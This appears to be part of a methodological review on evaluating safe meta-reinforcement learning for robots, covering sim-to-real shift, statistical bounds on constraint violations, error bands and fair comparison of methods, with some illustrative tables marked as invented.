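A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so a policy trained in simulation always faces some shift when it is used in the real world. Domain randomisation, a common remedy, trains one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different physical parameters. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting policy can meet its cost limit on average in simulation and still exceed it on a real robot.

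They prove a bound on the difference:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × D.

Here γ is the discount factor, D is the average distance between the next states in simulation and reality, and L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the bound multiplies D by 99. With a simulated cost of 20 and a limit of 25, the bound guarantees safety only if D is at most about 0.05. The real cost may be much lower than the bound, but a policy whose simulated cost is already at the limit has no margin for even a small mismatch.

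SPiDR creates a safety margin by adding a penalty to the cost wherever different versions of the simulator predict different next states. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then ran them for five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but broke them on both robots, whereas SPiDR's policies met them on both. None of the policies were updated on the robots.

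As and colleagues also varied the shift in two further simulated experiments. On a cart-pole task, they changed the range of a motor parameter and tried several weights for the penalty. A weight of 0.6 kept the cost within the limit at every size of shift but reduced the reward somewhat. With the simulated race car, they widened the range of throttle values in domain randomisation from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still violated the constraint in the test environment.

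The throttle result shows that judging coverage by one parameter can be misleading. The test version of the car included physical effects missing from the training simulator, and no range of throttle values could add them. SPiDR's penalty has a related weakness in principle, because all versions of a simulator can make similar predictions that are wrong.

The table compares what each study varied and what could change during its test.

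| Study | Shift | Separate results by size of shift | What changes during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moeini and colleagues | Hazards and goals move to the edge | One size | Behaviour, through the agent's history |
| Kwon and colleagues | The same, plus new cost limits | One size | Behaviour, and A-Lag's penalty |
| Tomashevskiy, shield | Traffic | Four levels | The shield's threshold |
| Tomashevskiy, LILAC+ | Traffic, driving style and sensor noise | Strongest shift only, in the main table | Safety constraints; the method also allows policy updates |
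| As and colleagues | Simulator to robot, or between simulators | Several sizes on cart-pole | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues | Physical parameters or a patient's movements | Heat maps over a continuous range | The estimate of hidden conditions |

No study in the table measures constraint violations during adaptation at several distances from the training tasks. The studies that track adaptation episode by episode test only one distance, and the clearest results across several distances come from fixed policies.

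### Plotting violations against distance

The missing experiment would measure adaptation on test tasks at increasing distances from the training tasks. Suppose a robot trains on floors with friction between 0.6 and 1.0, and researchers then test it on ten tasks at each of five friction values. The distance is zero inside the training range and 0.6 minus the friction below it. The costs in this table are invented, and the cost limit is 25.

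| Friction | Distance from training | Average cost after adaptation | Worst-task cost after adaptation | Average cumulative excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 15 | 21 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 | 23 | 95 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 18 | 29 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 22 | 41 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 31 | 70 | 310 |

The researchers should plot the last two columns against distance and mark 0.2, where worst-task cost first exceeds the limit. The true crossing lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and more tests in that range would locate it. The average cost doesn't exceed the limit until 0.4, where one task has a cost of 70.

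Cumulative excess has no such crossing here, because the robot violates the limit early in adaptation even on familiar floors. Its curve shows how quickly the harm grows with distance. Between distances of 0 and 0.2, it rises by more than half, while the average final cost rises by only 3. Every distance needs the same number of tasks and of episodes per task, or the worst-task costs won't be comparable.

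Distance is harder to measure when tasks differ in several ways, because the parameters have different units. A reasonable start is to divide each difference by the width of that parameter's training range and then combine the results. Cho and Sun's car tasks changed the circle, walls, hazards and cost limit together, so they would also need a separate curve for each change.

Researchers can shift layouts by varying the distribution they are drawn from. In SCARED's grid, they could replace the exponent with βx and test at β = −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The chance that a draw lands in the outermost ring would rise in nearly even steps, from 18% to 28%, 40%, 51% and 62%. Setting β to −0.5 reproduces the training distribution, and setting it to 0.5 reproduces the published test.

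Chen and colleagues' heat maps are an early form of such a plot. In the cart-pole task, they first trained a model with the pole's length, the pole's mass and the cart's mass all at 0.6. They then let it adapt to values drawn from 0.2 to 1.0 and mapped violations across that range. Most violations occurred in the corners, where all the parameters were far from 0.6. If a task counts as being in a corner when all three parameters are in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges, only 0.8% of tasks are in corners, so a random sample of 30 would probably contain none.

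Their other task shows that the direction of a shift can matter as much as its size. A robot arm had to deliver medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, whose head moved at random speeds. Most violations occurred when the head moved quickly forwards, towards the robot. Moving backwards at the same speed is an equally large shift from the initial training, where the head was stationary, but it is much less dangerous. Plotting violations against the size of the shift alone would average the two directions together, so each direction needs its own curve.

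These maps describe conditions that stay constant throughout an episode. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method infers current conditions without forecasting how they will change. If conditions can change during adaptation, the maps need a separate axis for the speed of change.

Tasks further from the training range aren't always harder, either. Safe AD did fairly well on SCARED's shifted grid, but its cost rose from episode to episode on Ant, where the speed limits were new values within the training range. A curve for an oracle that has also trained on the shifted tasks would show how much of any increase in cost comes from the tasks themselves.

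The plot supports a claim only over the range it covers, so the claim should state that range and what the researchers held constant. For the robot in the table, it could read: "We tested ten tasks at each friction value, with floor layout and sensor noise unchanged. Worst-task cost after adaptation was within the limit at friction values of 0.8 and 0.5 and above it at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2."

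## Running enough tasks, episodes and seeds

In the friction example, the robot stayed within the limit on all ten tasks with a friction of 0.5. A robot that exceeds the limit on one in five floors with this friction would still pass all ten tasks about 11% of the time. Testing on more tasks makes this less likely, but the strength of the evidence also depends on how many episodes the robot runs on each task and how many times the researchers train it from scratch.

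### Three sources of variation

Measured cost varies between seeds, between tasks, and between episodes of the same agent on the same task. These sources of variation are nested, since each trained agent faces many tasks and runs several episodes on each. Episodes on the same task share its hazards, and episodes from the same agent share its network, so 900 episodes carry much less information than 900 independent observations.

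Suppose researchers train three agents from different seeds and run each one for ten episodes on the same 30 tasks. The standard deviation of cost, a measure of its typical spread, is 3 between agents, 6 between tasks, and 15 between episodes of one agent on one task. If these effects simply add up, the variance of the overall mean is

3²/3 + 6²/30 + 15²/900 = 3 + 1.2 + 0.25 = 4.45.

Its square root, 2.1, is the standard error, the amount by which the mean would typically vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new seeds, tasks and episodes. Pooling the 900 episodes as if they were independent gives a variance of (3² + 6² + 15²)/900 = 0.3 and a standard error of 0.55, about a quarter of the correct value. If the mean cost is 22 and the limit is 25, the range within two standard errors of the mean is 17.8 to 26.2, which includes the limit. Pooling narrows that range to 20.9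 to 23.1, which is entirely below the limit.

| Seeds | Tasks | Episodes per task | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 900 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 3,600 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 3,600 | 1.83 |
| 12 | 30 | 10 | 3,600 | 1.42 |

Running four times as many episodes on each task barely reduces the uncertainty here, because most of it comes from having only three agents. Adding seeds would reduce it, but takes the most compute, since each seed requires another full meta-training run. How best to divide the available compute depends on the three standard deviations, which a small pilot experiment can roughly estimate.

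An average over training runs can also hide an unsafe run. Khattar and colleagues define the violation on a task as an expectation over the randomness of both the algorithm and the environment, so runs that return a safe policy can offset runs that return an unsafe one.

### Resampling seeds, tasks and episodes

For nested data, a bootstrap has to resample each level in turn. One repetition works as follows:

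1. Draw as many trained agents as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of test tasks as in the study, again with replacement. If all agents faced the same tasks, use one draw of tasks for all of them.
3. For each agent and task drawn, draw from the recorded episodes.
4. Calculate the summary, such as the average cumulative excess cost.

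After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval. When the summary covers the whole adaptation period, step 3 must draw entire adaptation runs rather than single episodes, because the costs at later adaptation steps depend on the data the agent gathered earlier. Step 2 uses the same draw of tasks for all three agents because drawing tasks separately for each would treat 30 tasks as 90 and cut the task part of the variance from 1.2 to 0.4.

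With three seeds, the bootstrap still gives intervals that are too narrow, because it can't draw an agent outside the range of the three trained agents. If agents' costs follow a symmetric distribution, all three lie on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time. With six seeds, all six lie on the same side only 3% of the time.

Much of the current concern with such intervals in reinforcement learning goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Its case study on Atari games found that conclusions based on single average scores often changed under a fuller statistical analysis. The paper recommends a stratified bootstrap, which resamples training runs separately for each game and keeps the set of games fixed. This works when the benchmark's games are the only tasks of interest. In meta-reinforcement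 learning the test tasks are a sample from a wider distribution, so the bootstrap has to resample tasks as well as runs.

The paper also recommends the interquartile mean, which is unsuitable for safety. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. In the invented comparison, method B has a cumulative excess of 0, 0, 0 and 75 on the four tasks, so its interquartile mean is 0. The paper's performance profiles are more useful. Applied to cost, they plot the share of runs above each possible value, so the share above the limit is the violation rate.

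Recent studies have adopted parts of this approach. Tomilin and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds in their benchmark. Kwon and colleagues (2026) give results for each seed and intervals over test tasks in an appendix. The seed affected the comparison between A-Lag and Safe AD. A-Lag had a lower mean cost with all three seeds for the car and Ant robots, but with only two of the three in the other environments.

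### What zero violations show

Many safety claims rest on a test in which nothing went wrong. Let p be the share of tasks in the distribution on which the agent violates the constraint. If researchers draw n tasks independently, the probability that they draw no violating task is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

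If a test of n independent trials finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the true share of trials with violations is roughly 3/n. If the true share were above this bound, the test would have found at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

| Test tasks, none in violation | Upper bound on the share of violating tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
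| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A bootstrap can't replace this calculation, because resampling 30 tasks without a violation always produces 30 tasks without a violation, which gives an interval from 0% to 0%. One violation among 30 tasks raises the upper bound from 9.5% to about 15%, and reaching a bound of 1% with one violation takes 473 tasks instead of 299.

The bound applies to one trained agent, and testing three agents on the same 30 tasks still samples only 30 tasks. The same formula applies to seeds. If three training runs all produce safe agents, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 63% of the time.

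Ni and Kamgarpour report safe exploration on ten test tasks. Even if no run violated a constraint, the share of violating tasks could be as high as 26%. They also prove a safety guarantee for their own algorithm that covers tasks outside the test. It holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where C is the number of representative tasks needed to cover all but a share δ of the distribution. If C is 10, reaching 95% takes a δ of about 0.001, and training then begins by sampling ln²(δ)/δ² tasks, or about 48 million. Simulated tasks take little compute, and such bounds are usually pessimistic, but the 95% guarantee applies to a far larger training phase than most researchers could run.

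Li and colleagues measured near-zero violations on 30 HalfCheetah tasks. Exactly zero violations would give a bound of 9.5%. However, the target speed exceeds the speed limit in only about half of the tasks. For those tasks the bound would be about 18%, because the test includes only about 15 of them.

The calculation assumes the tasks are independent draws from the distribution of interest. Hand-picked tasks don't meet this condition, and the bound no longer applies after a distribution shift. The calculation also assumes researchers judge each task without error, which is harder to ensure.

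### Rare violations within a task

Imagine that a constraint permits no collisions, and that on certain tasks a robot collides in one episode out of ten. A test with one episode per task will miss nine out of ten of these tasks. If s is the probability that the test detects a violating task, the upper bound becomes

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

| Episodes per task | Probability of detecting a violating task | Bound, 30 clean tasks | Bound, 299 clean tasks |
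|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 29 | 95% | 10% | 1.0% |

A policy tested for one episode on each of 30 tasks can record no collisions even if it sometimes collides on nearly every task. Too few episodes can also hide a violation of a limit on expected cost. A policy with a cost of 300 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest has an expected cost of 30, which is above a limit of 25, but a test of five episodes will show no cost at all about 59% of the time.

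A claim about the whole adaptation period needs enough episodes at every adaptation step. To learn how often a gradient-based agent is unsafe at step 3, researchers have to repeat the adaptation from step 0, as they always do for an agent that adapts using its history. The step-3 policy depends on the episodes the agent gathered at steps 0 to 2, so a second adaptation to the same task would lead to a different policy. Running more episodes with the first step-3 policy would only measure how often that policy is unsafe.

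Kwon and colleagues clear the history and restart each agent 15 times on every test task. On the grid, each restart lasts 50 episodes, so observing each episode number 15 times takes 750 episodes per task. Every restart also draws a new cost limit, so the 15 observations don't repeat the same conditions. If none of the 15 showed a violation at a given episode number, the probability of a violation at that episode, averaged over the cost limits, could still be up to 18%.

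Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm also needs many episodes to check its candidate policies during deployment. Apart from a fixed allowance for training error, its tolerance for a gap between predicted and observed averages after n episodes is

√(2 ln(4K/δ) / (n(1 − γ)²)),

where K is the total number of episodes, δ is here the accepted probability of error and γ is the discount factor. For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this is about 47.5/√n. Their theory keeps the cost of each time step between −1 and 1, so the discounted total lies between −10 and 10. Narrowing the tolerance to 1 would take about 2,260 episodes, more than twice the number available.

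### Error bands

Plots usually show a mean curve with a shaded band, which can represent the standard deviation, the standard error or a confidence interval. The standard deviation describes how much individual results differ, and it doesn't shrink systematically as researchers add more results. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean, and for n independent results it equals the standard deviation divided by √n. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean when there are many independent results, but 4.3 when there are only three.

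Three agents might have mean costs of 18, 21 and 24, with a limit of 25. Their average is 21, the standard deviation is 3 and the standard error is 1.73. The last column assumes that agents' costs follow a normal distribution.

| Band around the mean | Range | How often such a band contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 standard error | 19.3 to 22.7 | 58% |
| ±1 standard deviation | 18.0 to 24.0 | 77% |
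| ±2 standard errors | 17.5 to 24.5 | 82% |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.5 to 28.5 | 95% |

The first three bands stay below the limit, but the confidence interval crosses it. With three seeds each, Cho and Sun plot one standard error and Li and colleagues plot one standard deviation, neither of which is a 95% interval. For the same data, Li and colleagues' band would be 1.7 times as wide as Cho and Sun's.

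When a confidence interval crosses the limit, the true mean could be on either side, so the interval establishes neither compliance nor a violation, even if the mean curve is below the limit. Showing compliance requires only an upper bound, so a one-sided 95% bound is enough. In the example that bound is 26.1, which is still above the limit. With five seeds and the same mean and standard deviation, even the upper end of the two-sided interval would fall to 24.7.

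To claim that the average cost is within the limit at every adaptation step, researchers need an upper confidence bound below the limit at each step. They don't have to widen the bounds for the number of steps, because the claim can be wrong only if a step that is truly over the limit passes its own test. They do have to widen them when searching a curve for violations, because 16 steps give 16 chances of a false alarm.

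An error band also reflects only the variation used to compute it. Li and colleagues' band for the 30-task average reflects differences between seeds, but not the possibility that another 30 tasks would have been harder. Kwon and colleagues plot two standard errors over restarts, with 1,440 restarts per method on the grid. Restarts that share an agent or a task are not independent, so these bands are probably too narrow for new agents and new tasks.

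### Sample sizes in published studies

| Study | Trained agents | Test tasks | Episodes per adaptation step on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | 3 seeds | 32 on the grid, 30 in other environments | 1 per restart, 15 restarts |
| Moeini and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text | 1 per restart, over 100 cost limits |
| Li and colleagues | 3 seeds | 30 with different target speeds, 2 with different directions | Not stated |
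| Ni and Kamgarpour | One starting policy, computed directly | 10 | 1 |
| Cho and Sun | 3 seeds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Xu and Zhu | Not stated in their slides | Not stated in their slides | Not stated in their slides |

The largest test set in the table has 32 tasks, so even finding no violations would not rule out violations on up to 8.9% of tasks. Xu and Zhu base their claim of "strict safety compliance" on the highest cost on any test task. Noise tends to raise that maximum, but a low value is still weak evidence about untested tasks unless the reader knows how many tasks it covers.

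Larger experiments are possible in simulation. Greenberg and colleagues evaluated their agents on 1,000 test tasks with 30 seeds, but they measured reward, not safety. A more modest experiment could aim to show that an agent collides on at most about 5% of tasks, where a task counts if the agent collides in at least 10% of episodes at some adaptation step. That would take 59 tasks with 29 restarts on each, all without a collision, or 1,711 restarts per agent. Kwon and colleagues ran 480 per agent on the grid, so this test would need about 3.6 times as many. Using six seeds instead of three would also double the amount of meta-training.

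## Comparing methods on equal terms

A robot that never moves would pass the collision test just described. Testing on more tasks and seeds doesn't show whether the agent did anything useful, or whether the methods were tested on equal terms.

### Low cost without progress

Some agents in published benchmarks come close to this. In Spider Lift, a task in the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, a six-legged robot has to walk forwards while keeping certain feet off the ground. The cost limit is 25. On the easiest level, FOCOPS had a much lower cost than P3O (1.6 compared with 12.1), but it also earned a much lower reward (0.4 compared with 16.6). P3O earned almost as much as an algorithm that ignored cost. On the hardest level, five algorithms met the limit, but none earned a reward above 0.1. All five results count as successes under the benchmark's "percentage safe" metric.

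A positive reward doesn't prove that an agent has made progress. In Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot earns a bonus for staying upright as well as a reward for moving forwards. On the easiest level, FOCOPS earned 877 and P3O earned 9,137, so some or all of FOCOPS's reward may be for standing. Running a motionless policy on the same tasks would show how much reward an agent can get without moving.

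If a task has a clear goal, the success rate is easier to interpret. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends considering costs alongside the rate at which agents reach their goal, because some methods lower costs by keeping the agent in safe but unproductive regions.

Tomilin and colleagues also name a winner for each task, the algorithm with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. This rule usually keeps idle agents from winning, but a tiny difference in cost can decide the result. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of all eight algorithms, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 disqualified it. PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

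### Reward against cumulative cost

Plotting reward against cumulative cost avoids this sharp cut-off. The main criterion in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* was a similar plot of reward against the number of violations so far.

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a short period of adaptation. Its method, Marvel, starts with a policy and value estimates learned from recorded data, corrects the value estimates, and then improves the policy over a limited number of new episodes. The paper plots the highest reward so far against the total cost of all episodes so far. The plot shows which method reached the highest reward at a given cost and which reached a given reward at the lowest cost, and Marvel did best on both comparisons.

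Both axes have a weakness. On the reward axis, the highest reward so far may come from an unsafe policy. On BallRun, with a cost limit of 20, an agent trained from scratch had a reward of 1,056 and a cost of 75 after 100 updates. After 500 updates, its reward was 315 and its cost was 5.6, close to Marvel's 307 and 5.5. A curve of the highest reward so far would still show at least 1,056, although the policy that earned it had almost four times the allowed cost. Counting only rewards from policies within the limit would solve this.

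The horizontal axis includes cost that the limit allows. Each update in these experiments uses three episodes, so an agent with a cost of 19 in every episode would accumulate a total cost of 28,500 over 500 updates. Its cumulative excess cost would be zero, because it would never have exceeded the limit.

A comparison at matched reward reduces the plot to one number per method, the cumulative excess before the agent first reaches a chosen reward. Researchers should also report how many runs, if any, never reach that reward, because leaving them out would make a method that often fails look better than it is.

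Tomilin and colleagues (2026) report safety and speed separately, as cumulative violation and reward efficiency. Reward efficiency is the area under the reward curve divided by the length of training and by the best final reward of any constrained method on the task. P3O had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, but also violated its limit the most, so these measures alone don't show whether it is better than the other methods. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID are easier to compare because their average efficiencies were similar, at 0.51 and 0.48, and PPO-PID had the lower cumulative violation on every task where either exceeded the limit.

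### The starting policy

Differences in cumulative excess can come entirely from the agents' starting costs. Suppose that, as in the earlier comparison, a fast method lowers cost by 10 per step and a slow method by 5, until cost reaches 20. The limit is 25. The table shows each method's cumulative excess from the earlier starting cost of 60 and from a lower one.

| Starting policy | Cost at step 0 | Fast method | Slow method |
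|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Pretrained | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The fast method has the lower total excess when both methods begin from the same start, whether random or pretrained. But if a study gives the fast method the random start and the slow method the pretrained one, their totals are 80 and 30, and the slow method looks much safer. At step 0, before any updates, the excess is already 35 for the fast method and 15 for the slow one.

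Chen, Wei and colleagues include baselines with both kinds of start. "From Scratch" starts with random networks, while "Warm Start" starts with the same pretrained policy and value estimates as Marvel but doesn't correct them. The table shows their results on BallCircle, where the limit is again 20.

| Method | Reward, 100 updates | Cost, 100 updates | Reward, 500 updates | Cost, 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
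| Marvel | 580 | 19.2 | 604 | 19.8 |
| From Scratch | 171 | 88.9 | 242 | 10.9 |
| Warm Start | 55 | 0.0 | 177 | 18.5 |

Marvel's advantage over From Scratch could come from pretraining, so the comparison with Warm Start, which is also pretrained, is a better test of what Marvel adds. Pretraining doesn't always help, since From Scratch ended with a higher reward and a lower cost than Warm Start. The main text says that all the baselines use Marvel's rule for adjusting the weight on cost, but an appendix says that Warm Start doesn't. If the appendix is right, the comparison with Warm Start tests that rule as well as the corrected value estimates.

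The plots leave out step 0 on the grounds that every method starts from the same point, although From Scratch doesn't. The omission also hides how unsafe the shared starting policy can be. On CarRun, that policy had a cost of 72, more than three times the limit, as the results table shows.

Researchers testing an update rule should give every method the same starting point, as Ni and Kamgarpour did in their gridworld. To test whether meta-training produces a better starting point, they should vary the starting point and keep the update rule the same. An engineer choosing between complete methods may prefer to run each from its own starting point, but that comparison doesn't show which part of a method made it safer.

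### Interaction, limits, tuning and information

Episodes or time steps on the test task are a fairer unit of budget than updates, because one method may run three episodes per update and another 40. The size of the budget also affects how strong a baseline looks. A public library's version of SAC-Lagrangian used 1.5 million time steps on BallCircle, far more than Chen, Wei and colleagues allowed. When they ran the library's version under their own smaller budget, it performed about as well as their implementation. This suggests that their implementation is a fair baseline at that budget, but SAC-Lagrangian might do much better with more data.

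Pretraining on the same task should count towards the budget too. When Tomilin and colleagues tested whether safe algorithms benefit from starting with a policy that ignores cost, they used half the time steps to train that policy and the other half for safe training. On a robot-arm task, every algorithm except FOCOPS then ended above the cost limit.

Methods given the same cost limit may incur different costs. On Point Goal, SAC-Lagrangian settled at a cost of 5.4, far below the limit of 25, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the limit and got more reward. Some of that reward may come from taking more risk. Running each method under several limits would show how much reward each gets at a similar cost. Tomilin and colleagues did this for PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

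Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. With default settings on Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 50, while PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O earned between 25 and 34. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered the clip setting, which limits how much each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The other three algorithms rose to between 81 and 82, with costs still close to the limit. FOCOPS has no clip setting, and its best reward in their tests of other settings was 71. Sharing default settings therefore does not ensure equal tuning. A fairer procedure tries the same number of settings for each method and chooses among them on validation tasks.

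Access to information is harder to equalise. Ni and Kamgarpour distinguish two kinds of access. During meta-training, their algorithm can query the simulator for the outcome of any action in any state, but on the test task it can only run a policy from a starting state and observe the result. An algorithm with simulator-style access to the test task could learn that a state is dangerous without sending the robot there. Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes even more, namely that the test task is known. If methods need different information, researchers can run a baseline with and without the extra information to measure how much it helps.

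### What published baselines can establish

Khattar and colleagues use the same algorithm within each task and compare ways of initialising it. Their own method learns a starting policy from earlier tasks. The alternatives are a random policy, a policy from one earlier task, the average of all earlier policies, and a version of that average that updates as tasks arrive. On dissimilar Acrobot tasks, starting from the policy from one earlier task led to higher rewards but violated both constraints. Simple averaging did badly even on similar tasks. They suggest that the tasks interfere with one another. This is plausible because averaging a policy that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right could produce a policy that hits it.

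This design comes close to isolating the effect of the starting policy, but their method also adapts the learning rate to each task. They credit part of its success to that, so the starting policy alone may not explain the gap. The experiment supports the claim that their method beats simple ways of reusing old policies, but it compares it with no other meta-learning method, so it can't show that theirs is the safest.

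Li and colleagues compare three agents that infer the task from their history and share the same settings, so differences in safety probably come from the safety mechanism. But they don't state the cost limit for PEARL-Lagrangian, the baseline that constrains expected cost. If the limit was 10 unsafe time steps per episode, an agent with 8 would satisfy its constraint, even though it looks unsafe next to a method designed for zero.

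Li and colleagues leave out the gradient-based safe methods of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu because they could not get satisfactory performance from them within their interaction budget. They suggest that these methods may need more data, which is reasonable because gradient-based methods usually need new episodes for every update, but poor tuning could also explain the poor performance. Without results, a reader can't tell whether the omitted methods failed on reward, safety or both, so the experiment doesn't show that Li and colleagues' method is safer than these methods. Plotting the omitted methods' results at the shared budget and at a larger one would show whether data was the problem.

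### Violations during meta-training

Meta-training can involve far more unsafe behaviour than adaptation, but whether this matters depends mainly on where the meta-training happens. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that unsafe exploration is usually not a concern in a simulator but could be catastrophic in the real world. They recommend measuring safety over all of the agent's actual experience, not only in separate test episodes.

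If meta-training uses real equipment, a study should always report the violations that occur during it. They belong in a separate column from violations during adaptation, because meta-training happens once and adaptation happens on every new task. If meta-training on real robots has a total excess cost of 30,000 and lowers the excess cost on each later task from 80 to 20, the robots would have to adapt to 500 tasks before the reduction offset the excess cost of meta-training.

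The number of violations during simulated training is useful to anyone considering training on real robots, even though simulated violations harm nobody. Violations that occur while collecting recorded data matter for the same reason. Chen, Wei and colleagues pretrain partly on data from a random policy but count cumulative cost only from the new episodes. That is fine for simulated data, but if a real car had produced the data, its collisions would need to be included.

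### Choosing the metric in advance

Even with equal conditions, the choice of metric can decide the winner. Methods A and B from the invented comparison change places several times.

| Metric | A | B | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at step 4 | 10 | 21.25 | A |
| Average cumulative excess, steps 0 to 4 | 37.5 | 18.75 | B |
| Highest cumulative excess on any task, steps 0 to 4 | 50 | 75 | A |
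| Average cumulative excess over 25 steps | 37.5 | 93.75 | A |

A's developers could truthfully report the final cost, and B's developers the average cumulative excess over five steps. They needn't be choosing the favourable metric deliberately, since a researcher who looks at several metrics may sincerely find that one the most meaningful.

The risk grows with the number of metrics. Suppose two methods are equally safe, and each of five metrics has an even chance of favouring the researcher's own method. If the metrics were independent, at least one would favour it 97% of the time. Real safety metrics overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 50%.

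Choosing the main metric before running the test tasks removes this freedom. The plan should also fix the adaptation period, the episodes that count, the cost limit, the baselines and the amount of tuning. Researchers can use validation tasks to check beforehand whether the metric is informative, since a metric that is zero for every method can't distinguish between them. For methods A and B, the plan could read: "We will compare average cumulative excess cost over steps 0 to 4, counting every data-gathering episode, and report the reward at each step beside it." If another metric later proves more informative, the researchers can add it and say that they chose it after seeing the results.
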